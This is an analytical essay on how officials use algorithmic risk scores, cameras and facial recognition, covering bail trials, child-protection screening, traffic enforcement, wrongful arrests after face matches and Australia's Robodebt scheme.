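In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on the defendant's age and criminal record. A local formula turned the scores into a recommendation to release the defendant without payment or to require cash bail. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that the random assignment lasted 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

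Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. They couldn't know how defendants who had to post bail would have behaved without it, but random assignment let them compare the judge's mistakes with and without the score. In a hypothetical example with two similar groups of 1,000 defendants, the judge releases 750 people without the score, and 150 of them commit a crime. With the score, she releases 740, and 140 of them do. In each group, she has released 600 people who stayed out of trouble. Since the groups are alike, each has the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, whatever that number is. The score has therefore prevented 10 mistaken releases without causing any more needless bail.

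In the real data, the score made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes. It did affect her decisions, since she disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases when she couldn't see it and 25% when she could. But she required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way.

In a second trial, in Utah, judges decided from paper files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 9,855 cases. The table shows how often judges in the two trials rejected each recommendation, with percentages calculated from the published figures. "Release" means the judge didn't require cash bail, although the defendant may have stayed in jail for another reason.

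| Recommendation and decision | Judge couldn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: score favours release, judge sets bail | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County: score favours bail, judge releases | 57% | 48% |
| Utah: score favours release, judge sets bail | 80% | 72% |
| Utah: score opposes release, judge releases | 15% | 16% |

Neither trial fits Ford's prediction. The Dane County judge was more lenient than the tool, while the Utah judges were much harsher, setting bail in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the tool recommended release. The judges' own habits therefore mattered more than the score.

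Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the recommendation had decided every case in Dane County, it would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge did, especially for non-white defendants. Some of the extra needless bail comes from where the county set its thresholds, since the formula recommended bail in about 36% of cases and the judge required it in about 25%. A more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, whose model chose better than New York's judges. The Dane County results are also interim and concern a single judge.

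In Utah, the judges who saw the score set bail less often, and Imai and colleagues show that whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm one thinks bail does. They also criticise risk scores for leaving out how much bail would reduce the risk. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of being arrested again if released without bail. Bail would reduce the chance to 10% for the first and leave it unchanged for the second. Both get the same score, but the judge has a reason to require bail only for the first. A judge who ignores the score may be making a mistake, or she may have seen that bail would do no good.

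### Which overrides help?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They used differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness.

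Their evidence suggests that the successful judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and that the others overreacted to striking events. This partly answers Green's argument that people can't check a machine that predicts better than they do. An official who is the worse forecaster overall can still check the machine if she recognises the cases where she has relevant information that it lacks.

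Suppose an algorithm gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. In 30 of the 200 cases it gets wrong, the official reviewing them knows a decisive fact that isn't in the data, such as that the defendant was in hospital when he missed his last court date. If she overrides only those 30, the total rises to 830 correct decisions. But if she also overrides 200 of the other cases on a hunch that is no better than chance, she reverses about 165 correct decisions and corrects about 35 wrong ones. The total then falls to about 700, compared with 800 for the algorithm alone. A rule that lets officials override whenever they like permits both the informed overrides and the hunches.

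A court that wanted to let only the best 10% of judges override the algorithm would first have to identify them, which takes many cases per judge and careful statistics. But a court could tell its judges how their past overrides turned out, which few of them ever learn.

Some overrides look like mistakes only because the judge has a different goal. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

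Part of the reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long given lighter sentences to young people because a teenager is less to blame than a forty-year-old. A judge who ignores a high score for that reason is applying a principle that the score leaves out. If Virginia had forced judges to follow the score, it would have changed its sentencing policy, not just improved its predictions. The study therefore gives some support to Ford's view that these decisions involve values, but it also shows judges acting on those values after seeing the score.

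### A trial in child protection

The best evidence for combining officials and algorithms comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in a Colorado county with 4,681 children reported as possibly abused or neglected. The county could investigate only about 30% of reports. Teams of around five social workers met each weekday morning to choose which to investigate, usually within minutes.

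For a random half of the families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the household's history with child protection. Workers didn't have to use it, but their notes show they consulted it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

The researchers then checked hospital records across the state. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer admissions for injuries. Harm, measured by an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, was 0.05 standard deviations lower. With the score, social workers investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer of those who were healthier. They didn't investigate more families overall or shift their investigations towards children with high scores.

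The score helped workers even though they weren't following it. It summarised a history they could already look up, and Grimon and Mills think this saved the teams from searching through old records, so they could discuss what had changed in the family. The teams' notes support this, because those with the score paid more attention to family structure and recent changes. The score didn't include the new allegation, but workers could see when that made it misleading. A long history with the agency produces a high score even if the latest report is trivial, while a child with no history may have a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse.

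The result for the harm index was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had specified the index's six parts before the trial but not the combined index. Hospital visits are also an imperfect measure of abuse. Still, the trial provides better evidence than most studies of officials advised by algorithms, because it measured what happened to the children and not just whether the workers agreed with a prediction.

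Workers with the score also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, which brought the rate closer to that for other low-scoring children. There was no detectable increase in harm. Only about 4% of the children were Black, so this finding is less certain. The result is the opposite of what happened in Green and Chen's experiments, perhaps because the score gave the teams a reason to leave some families alone.

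### Officials who rarely disagree

Elsewhere, officials have behaved much as Ford predicted. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, they did so in only about 0.6% of cases. Critics attributed this to clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

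Spain's VioGén system estimates how much danger a woman faces after she reports violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer answers questions about the case, and the software produces a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level, which is an important safeguard because an underestimate can be fatal. But the Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the software's rating in 95% of cases.

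These rates don't show how many of the ratings were wrong. They may also understate officials' influence, because an official who fills in the questionnaire can change an answer to get the result she wants, and nobody will record that as an override. Still, a clerk who changes 6 results in 1,000 is unlikely to be examining each case independently. Polish clerks almost never used their formal power to disagree, while Utah judges with the same power used it constantly. It is therefore hard to predict how often officials will overrule an algorithm when the law requires only that they be able to.

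### Why the results differ

One reason is the information the official has. Colorado's social workers had the new allegation, which the software lacked, and knew what went into the score. An official who sees only the information the algorithm used can hardly improve on its advice, except by catching an error in the data.

How officials use the advice also depends on their workload. A Polish clerk with a queue outside her door saved time by accepting the profile, whereas the Colorado teams used the time the score saved to discuss the case. Workload also affects which cases get an exception. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers could send a household to an emergency shelter or to scarce transitional housing. It inferred the usual rule from past assignments and counted departures from it. Departures in favour of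 a type of housing increased when places there became free. Departures were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year.

Pokharel and colleagues explain part of this by assuming that caseworkers can make only a limited number of exceptions. Suppose a caseworker has one exception left and two cases to come. Half of all cases offer no benefit from an exception, and the other half offer an average benefit of 10, so she can expect to gain 5 by saving it for the second case. She should use it on the first only if the benefit there is greater than 5. This is sensible for the caseworker, but it makes a family's chance of an exception depend on when its case arrives. Staffing might also explain the Mondays, so the data can't show that caseworkers think this way. These caseworkers also weren't responding to advice from software, but an agency that gives its staff little room to override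 such advice should expect similar rationing.

Officials also think about who will be blamed. If a judge releases a man against a tool's advice and he kills somebody, the newspapers will print the score and her name. If she jails a man who would have come back to court, nobody will find out. She therefore has a reason to override advice to release but not advice to detain. This fits Utah and several other American jurisdictions that Green describes, but not Dane County.

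A recommendation to release can also protect a judge. The economist Alex Albright studied bail in Kentucky and found that recommending leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases. She suggests that they could blame the recommendation if something went wrong. Ford warned about this behaviour, but here it may have kept some people out of jail. Whether blaming the machine does harm therefore depends on which mistakes officials were making out of fear.

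Rules about when officials must give reasons can make them more or less likely to follow an algorithm's advice. Some agencies make staff write a justification, or get a supervisor's approval, only when they override the advice. This may discourage overrides based on hunches, but it also makes agreement the easiest choice for a busy official who has noticed a real mistake. Asking for reasons in every case would remove that incentive, though it would take time. Agencies can also make staff record a provisional decision before they see the advice, which Green says has improved results in experiments. Similarly, the Colorado teams read out the whole allegation before looking at the score, and everyone had to agree on the final decision.

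### Advice written by a language model

All the tools in these field studies produced a score, a category or a simple recommendation. A language model can give an official several pages of argument, so these studies are only indirect evidence about a plan like Nevada's, in which a referee would sign or revise a ruling that software had drafted.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model on the Dane County cases as a replacement for the judge, not as her adviser. They gave Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, the facts behind the risk scores and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice. It would have required needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. Current models are much more capable, and this one had only a short list of facts about each defendant, so we can infer little from the result about what a better model could do with the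 full file.

An explanation could make oversight harder. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when they were wrong. In one experiment, this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Language models easily write plausible explanations. But a draft ruling, unlike a score of 8 out of 10, contains claims that a referee can check. If it says that a claimant missed a deadline on 3 March, the referee can look at the date on the letter.

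An agency could find out which effect is stronger before it relies on such drafts. It could take old appeals whose facts are well established, insert errors into some of the drafts, and see how many the referees catch in the five minutes they would have for each case. It should also give some referees the same files without a draft, because referees working alone make mistakes too.

### Approval before use

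Green's proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, resembles that test. He wants the main check to happen when an agency decides whether to adopt a tool, rather than relying on the official who handles each case. Before adopting a tool, the agency would have to publish a justification. Some uses would be banned, and for the rest the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted.

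If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, Green would let the algorithm do most or all of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, he would leave it to people. In the remaining cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions. Green suggests testing how people decide with the algorithm's help, first with members of the public and then with officials, and continuing to monitor this after launch.

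The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like the public comment process for new regulations.

This would answer much of Green's complaint about blame, because the leaders who chose the tool would have put their reasons in writing. It would also reveal faults that a caseworker can't see in a single file, such as the discriminatory pattern in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

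Green's proposal is weakest on the order of the tests. An experiment with members of the public wouldn't have predicted the Colorado results, which depended on experienced workers discussing real allegations. If an agency had to prove a benefit before any real use, it might reject a tool that would have kept children out of hospital. A council could avoid this by first approving a limited trial, with random assignment and a date on which the tool is switched off unless the results justify keeping it. Green is more persuasive that the burden of proof should fall on the agency. Some officials improve on an algorithm's advice but many don't, so an agency that offers human review as its safeguard should have to show that its own reviewers catch mistakes.

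## Cameras and detectors in use

Agencies rarely publish how often their staff reject what a machine flags, but Queensland has done so for its phone and seatbelt cameras. Software searches photographs for drivers holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt, and officials decide whether to send a fine. This is close to the arrangement Ford recommends, except that the software also selects which drivers people will suspect, and Ford reserves suspicion for humans.

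### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

The company Acusensus developed the cameras, which Queensland first used in July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. They take several pictures of every passing vehicle. The state chooses sites where phone use or unworn seatbelts have contributed to deaths or injuries, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*.

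The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the totals for each step in 2024. The software may assess the same photograph twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. The last two percentages in the table are calculated from the audit's rounded totals.

| Step | Who decides | Cases received | Cases passed on | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
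| Filtering | Software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| First review | A person at the outside supplier | 2.7 million | 137,000 | About 95% |
| Second review | Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office | 137,000 | 114,000 (fines) | About 17% |

The software makes by far the most decisions, nearly all of them in the driver's favour. If it misses a phone, nobody gets a fine. The transport department checks every week that the software's results agree with human assessments, but the audit doesn't show how many offences the software misses.

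The supplier's staff rejected about 19 of every 20 flags. If the state had fined everyone the software flagged, it would have sent about 24 times as many notices. But the software's threshold is loose partly because people check the flags. The auditors say reviewing so many flags lets people check more of the software's work while its accuracy improves. Without reviewers, the state would presumably have chosen a stricter threshold and missed more offences.

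At the revenue office, officials rejected about one case in six, even though a person had already approved each one. The Polish job-centre clerks and Spanish police officers rarely changed their computers' ratings. One likely reason for the difference is that an official can see in a photograph whether a driver is holding a phone, but a clerk can't see whether someone will find work.

The Queensland Government says that only authorised revenue office staff decide whether a driver has committed an offence. They do decide every fine, but the supplier's staff had already dismissed more than 2.5 million flags, which officials never considered. This seems acceptable, because a wrongly dismissed flag spares a driver a fine, and officials review every case in which a driver could lose money.

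These figures don't show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. The total includes fines that the state later withdrew, and the audit doesn't count them separately. In WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*, the traffic lawyer Avinash Singh says that such cameras often mistake wallets and glasses cases for phones, and that drivers can't tell how carefully anyone reviewed the picture. He earns his living from contested fines and gives no error rate. Still, his complaint about the review is reasonable, since a driver has to go to court to dispute a fine.

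Some disputes concern the rule or the penalty rather than the camera's accuracy. IBTimes UK's *Woman Had Phone Face-Down on Her Lap While Driving* describes a Queensland driver who was fined A$1,251, although she said both hands were on the wheel. Queensland forbids drivers to rest a phone on any part of the body, so the camera had detected a real offence. In New South Wales the fine for a phone on the lap is A$423, according to Young Witness' *Mobile phone and seatbelt detection camera program expanded*. Better detection would not settle which amount is fair. A ban on phones in laps is also easier to enforce by camera than a ban on distracted driving would be, because a photograph can show where the phone is but not what the driver is thinking about.

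### What the auditors found missing

Since September 2024, Queensland has required its agencies to assess the ethical risks of each AI system they use. A year later, the transport department still hadn't done a full ethical assessment of the cameras. It had done a privacy assessment, which covered some questions about discrimination and accountability. It also had no central list of its AI systems, and the Queensland Audit Office noted that without one the department couldn't consistently tell where staff were using AI or what the risks were.

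The auditors didn't report that the missing assessment had harmed any driver. They credited the department with several safeguards, including software that crops out irrelevant parts of a picture before the supplier's staff see it. But a proper assessment could raise questions that can't be answered from the yearly totals, such as whether the software flags people in dark clothes more often because their seatbelts are harder to see. In the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), the Auditor-General, Rachel Vagg, called keeping humans in the loop an important control, but she also wanted agencies to train those humans and check each system's inputs and outputs. The department told the auditors it would adopt the state's framework for assessing AI risks by the end of 2025, iTnews reported.

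Western Australia planned to start issuing fines and licence penalties from four similar fixed cameras on 1 December 2026. The day before, 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026) reported that the Seatbelt Advocacy Group had accused the technology of penalising innocent drivers. Western Australia could answer part of that accusation by publishing the same kinds of figures as Queensland, along with the number of fines it withdraws.

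### Chicago's cameras and Chicago's police

A speed camera applies the same threshold to everyone who passes it, while a police officer chooses which drivers to stop. To find out whether cameras make enforcement fairer, researchers need to know who is on the road. Earlier studies often compared the drivers police stopped with the neighbourhood's residents, but many drivers are only passing through.

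Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *The Racial Composition Of Road Users, Traffic Citations, And Police Stops*, addressed this problem with mobile phone location data from about 46 million trips in the Chicago region. Phones don't record their owners' race, so the researchers estimated it from the census area each road user came from. Suppose 600 drivers on a road come from an area where 80% of residents are Black, and 400 come from an area where 5% are. The estimate would be 480 Black drivers from the first area and 20 from the second, or half of the traffic. The method assumes that drivers are typical of their area, which may not be true.

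The researchers then compared these estimates with the city's 2019 records of nearly 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 tickets from about 160 cameras (Dean, 2024, *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police*). On a road where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54% of the camera tickets but about 70% of the police stops. A Black driver on such a road was therefore about 1.2 times as likely as another driver to get a camera ticket, and 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by police.

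In *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, Xu, Levinson and colleagues conclude that the cameras "don't have racial bias". Their comparison supports only a weaker claim, because police and cameras enforce different laws. More than half of Chicago's police stops in 2023 concerned number plates, registration or equipment. Poorer drivers may be more likely to have a broken taillight, which a speed camera doesn't detect. In the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024), Levinson said that different rates of offending alone can't explain the racial gap in stops, but he was assuming that camera violations and other violations follow a similar pattern by race.

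*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about officers' choices, because it uses location records that show how fast each of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida was going. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23% to 34% more in fines. Differences in accidents or repeat offences didn't explain the gap. The researchers suspect animus against minorities, though they couldn't observe officers' motives.

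The findings also suggest that speed cameras could reduce selective enforcement, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, which cautions that they may not hold outside Florida or for people who don't drive for Lyft. Even so, the two studies make a good case for taking decisions about speeding enforcement away from officers. Bias here is more likely to come from an officer than from a radar unit with a fixed threshold. The unit doesn't learn from past stops, so Ford's worry that software will preserve past prejudice doesn't apply to it.

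### Where the cameras are and who can pay

A camera can treat everyone who passes it alike and still be part of an unequal system. In a hypothetical example, two roads have equal traffic. On the first, 80% of drivers are Black and the camera issues 1,000 tickets. On the second, 20% are Black and the camera issues 100. If each camera tickets Black drivers in proportion to their share of traffic on its road, they get 820 of the 1,100 tickets, or about 75%, although they make up half of the drivers on the two roads.

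A ProPublica analysis published in January 2022 found that majority-Black ZIP codes in Chicago had 27% of the city's households but received 38% of camera tickets between 2015 and 2019. The city had spread its cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, but the roads differed. One camera on a four-lane road beside a steel plant in a mostly Black neighbourhood issued 22,389 tickets in 2020. Another, on a two-lane street beside a park in a whiter and richer area, issued five. Both roads had a 30 mph speed limit, but the second had a pedestrian island and bright crosswalks that slowed drivers.

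Streetsblog Chicago (2022) disputed that road width caused the racial disparities. If road design does matter, however, the city could reduce speeding at the first site by rebuilding the road, which would also protect pedestrians. Ticketing drivers costs the city less than rebuilding the road, and it brings in money.

Police patrols create a similar problem. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* examined speeding stops in ten American cities. Areas with 10% of a city's residents contained between 56% and 76% of its stops, so small changes in where police worked could greatly change which groups they stopped. The disparities didn't always fall on the same group. A city that replaces officers with cameras still chooses where to enforce the limit, but a camera's location is public and easier to question than a patrol's.

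Elected politicians also choose the speed at which cameras issue tickets. In March 2021, Chicago began fining drivers for going 6 to 10 mph over the limit. Previously, the cameras had only ticketed those going at least 11 mph over. The city already knew from early research that drivers from Black neighbourhoods received the most tickets. A more accurate camera couldn't have resolved the dispute between Mayor Lori Lightfoot's office, which defended the change by citing a sharp rise in traffic deaths, and critics who called it a money grab.

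The same fine also costs some people more. A $100 ticket in Chicago can grow to $244 with late penalties. ProPublica cites research by Stacey Sutton and Nebiyou Tilahun that found extra charges on almost half of low-income residents' tickets, compared with 17% of upper-income residents' tickets. If each late $100 ticket reached the maximum, the average would be about $170 for low-income residents and $124 for upper-income residents. Chicago announced a pilot scheme that would halve fines for low-income residents. A city could also scale every fine to income, as some Scandinavian countries do. Either remedy would reduce the unfairness without letting police choose whom to stop again.

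### Do the cameras prevent injuries?

How evenly speed cameras issue fines matters little unless they also make roads safer. Many studies compare crashes before and after a camera goes up, but cities tend to put cameras where crashes have recently been frequent. An unusually bad year is often followed by a better one even without a camera, so a simple before-and-after comparison can make a useless camera look effective.

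The best recent evidence comes from New York City, which installed 2,000 speed cameras in stages between 2014 and 2023. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) uses the staggered timing to compare changes in places that had received cameras with changes in places that hadn't. For example, if monthly collisions fell from 100 to 80 near new cameras and from 100 to 95 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the cameras would be 20 minus 5, or 15 fewer collisions a month. This estimate assumes that, without the cameras, collisions would have changed by the same amount in both places.

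One New York study found that collisions fell by 30% and injuries by 16% over the seven months after cameras were introduced. A second, summarised in NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior*, found a 14% fall in crashes, but it covered 2019 to 2021, when the pandemic disrupted traffic. In Chicago, Sutton and Tilahun estimated that speed cameras reduced fatal and severe-injury crashes by 15%. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but all three studies found one.

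Cameras don't work equally well everywhere. *25 years of providing evidence on road safety interventions*, a review of evaluations in Barcelona, reports that speed cameras reduced collisions with injuries by 27% after two years but had no effect on arterial roads. Some studies measure only speed. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Cameras cut speeding by 45 per cent in Toronto school zones* (2025) is encouraging, since slower cars do less damage, but it doesn't show how many children avoided injury.

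The New York researchers wrote in Vital City that a new camera issues many tickets in its first month and far fewer over the next few months, as drivers learn where it is. This counts against the complaint that cities install cameras only for revenue. New York's light camera penalties also partly answer Hartzog's objection that automation makes lenient laws harsh. A camera ticket there costs $50 and adds no points to the driver's licence, while a police ticket can cost hundreds of dollars and add three or more points. Automated enforcement can therefore catch many more drivers with a lighter penalty for each. The weakness is that some drivers collect hundreds of tickets and keep speeding.

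There is less evidence that phone and seatbelt cameras prevent injuries. The New South Wales transport agency told Young Witness that as many as one vehicle in 400 had a driver breaking the phone law when camera enforcement began, compared with about one in 1,200 in 2025. Some drivers may have stopped using their phones, while others may have learned to hide them. The Monash University Accident Research Centre estimated that using the cameras to enforce seatbelt laws could prevent about 17 to 26 deaths, but that figure comes from a model of how drivers might respond, not from crash records.

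### Plate readers and armed stops

A driver can get her money back after a mistaken fine, but a mistaken detection that sends armed police to her car may do harm before anyone can correct it.

One night in 2009, a San Francisco police camera misread a 3 on Denise Green's number plate as a 7, which matched her Lexus to a stolen truck. The camera's photograph was too blurry to read, and the officers who received the alert passed it on by radio without confirming the plate. A sergeant stopped her without reading the whole plate himself. Officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her while she knelt on the road. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful because the police had relied on an unconfirmed alert. Any of the officers could have caught the mistake by comparing the car with the description of the truck.

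In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, drew guns on Brittney Gilliam and four children in her car, made them lie on the ground and handcuffed some of them. The camera had read the plate number correctly, but the number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana, and Gilliam's car had Colorado plates. A more accurate camera wouldn't have helped, because the number was matched without checking the state, and the officers didn't notice that they were looking at a car. The city agreed in 2024 to pay the family $1.9 million.

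Raising the threshold might have prevented Green's stop, but it would also have missed some stolen cars, as in the earlier arithmetic. It would not have helped Gilliam. Both families would have been safe if the police had required an officer to compare the plate, state and type of vehicle before drawing a gun. Even a perfect match identifies only the vehicle, and the driver may be someone other than the owner. In *Kansas v. Glover*, the Supreme Court accepted that risk for a brief stop.

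These stops are awkward for Ford's distinction because a human officer decided to make each one, as Ford requires. He could reply that the alert had already marked the driver as a suspect, which he doesn't allow AI to do. But once the software has read the plate, looking it up in a list of stolen vehicles is an ordinary database search. Banning AI from policy wouldn't prevent an officer from typing in the same number and making the same mistake.

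### Live facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition works much like a plate reader, except that people can't change their faces. Police load photographs of wanted people into a watchlist. Software converts each passing face into numbers, compares them with the watchlist, and alerts officers if the similarity exceeds a threshold. An officer then compares the camera image with the watchlist photograph and decides whether to approach the person.

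London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. The system produced about 2,000 alerts, and the force counted 10 of them as false. The force described this as an error rate of 0.0003%, which is the share of all scanned faces that led to a false alert. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which was about 0.5%. That is still low, and far better than in the force's early trials. In 2019, University of Essex researchers could confirm only 8 of 42 matches from those trials as correct.

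Eight of the 10 people in the false alerts were Black. Ten cases are too few to estimate the disparity precisely, but earlier tests give a reason to take it seriously. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the force's software and found no statistically significant racial difference in false alerts at the stricter settings. At looser settings, the software produced more false alerts for Black people. The choice of setting therefore affects how false alerts are distributed by race as well as how many there are.

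British police have faced this choice with another system, which searches a national database for a suspect's face after a crime. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold after tests found more false matches for women and Black people, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The software applied the threshold it was given, and the police chiefs chose to accept a known bias in exchange for more leads.

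Officers can also respond badly to an alert. In 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to prevent knife crime, after a false alert. By his account, they kept him for more than 20 minutes and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them identification. The software made the first mistake, but an officer who treats an alert as a reason to check should let the person go once the check is done. Thompson and Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch took the force to the High Court, arguing that its policy gave officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras.

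The leading ruling on how much freedom officers have in using facial recognition came in 2020, when the Court of Appeal decided a case that Ed Bridges had brought against South Wales Police. The force had scanned his face in a shopping street and at a protest. The judges ruled against the force because its rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. It had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force argued that an officer always checked an alert before acting, but the court thought this wasn't enough to meet the force's equality duty, since people also make mistakes when identifying faces. The judges did not find that the scanning was out of proportion to its benefits.

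The judges thus traced the legal problem mostly to human choices that Ford would call policy. Their ruling supports his view that those choices are more than technical details. It also shows that a police force can limit AI to what Ford counts as sensing and still break the law.

### Arrests after a face match

American police more often use facial recognition after a crime, to identify someone in a photograph or video. The search usually returns a list of the most similar faces in the database, even if the culprit isn't there. The top match may therefore be an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

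In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched a poor image from a shop's camera with an old driving-licence photograph of him. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams even though she had seen the theft only on video.

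The line-up added little to the evidence from the software's match. Suppose a search covers 5 million faces and one innocent person in a million closely resembles the thief. The search could find five such people. If police put one of them in a line-up with five men who look less like the thief, a witness will probably pick him, mostly because of the same resemblance that the software found. Police need another kind of evidence, such as a phone record that places him near the shop.

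Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. Police there may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial-recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They must also have independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they use such a line-up. The department agreed to review its cases back to 2017 as well. These rules rightly focus on how police use a match. The poor image made an error likely, but the detective treated a possible resemblance as grounds for arrest without doing the work that would have cleared Williams.

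In 2023, before the settlement, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. They had again followed a face search with a photo line-up. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial-recognition matches, and found that police had skipped basic steps such as checking alibis. The true number is probably higher, because police don't always tell defendants that they used the software.

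Green's warning that human review can make a bad tool look safe applies to these cases. Each arrest involved a detective and sometimes a witness, but these people started from the software's suggestion. Detroit's rules may work better than a general instruction to use judgement, because a supervisor can check whether the file contains independent evidence.

### A gun alert at a school

In October 2025, software from the company Omnilert flagged a possible gun in the hands of Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He said he had been holding a crisp packet. Human reviewers checked the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The school's principal didn't realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Police arrived with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched Allen before they discovered the mistake.

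The software raised a false alarm, but a cautious threshold is easy to defend if somebody checks each alert within seconds. The reviewers did their job and cancelled the alert. The main failure came afterwards, when the cancellation didn't change what the principal did. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended. That may be true of the software, but the system that put Allen in handcuffs also included the principal and the police.

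Guns are so rare in schools that most alerts from even very accurate software will be false. Suppose a county has 100 schools, each with one false alert a month, and cameras capture one real gun a year across the county. There will be 1,200 false alerts for each true one. A school might still want the software, since many people could die if a gun is missed. But it should plan its response for the usual case, in which the student has no gun. For example, a reviewer could confirm each alert before it goes, with the picture, to anyone who might call the police. This would delay the response to a real attack, so the school would have to decide how many seconds of delay it could accept.

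## Automated benefit decisions and penalties that failed

The police let Taki Allen go once they saw that he had no gun. A mistaken benefit decision can do harm for much longer, because an agency may pursue someone for years over money she doesn't owe. It may also send the same demand to thousands of other people. Inquiries, auditors and courts have examined several such failures closely enough to distinguish what the software did from what officials, ministers and judges did.

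### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used a program to compare the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records and identify overpayments. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only their pay for the whole year. If the reported income didn't match the tax records and the person didn't supply better information, the program calculated their benefits as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

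Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims a benefit from January to June. In a simplified scheme, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She truthfully reports no income while on the benefit and receives the full A$550. The program averages her A$13,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, which gives A$500 a fortnight. On that income she would be entitled to only A$350, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It bills her for A$2,600 that she does not owe.

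Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but many people who claim benefits do casual work or have just lost a job, so the method was least reliable for the people the department applied it to. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry, called it a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Officials had usually asked employers for pay records before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the records, and if they didn't respond, the department averaged their income. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier.

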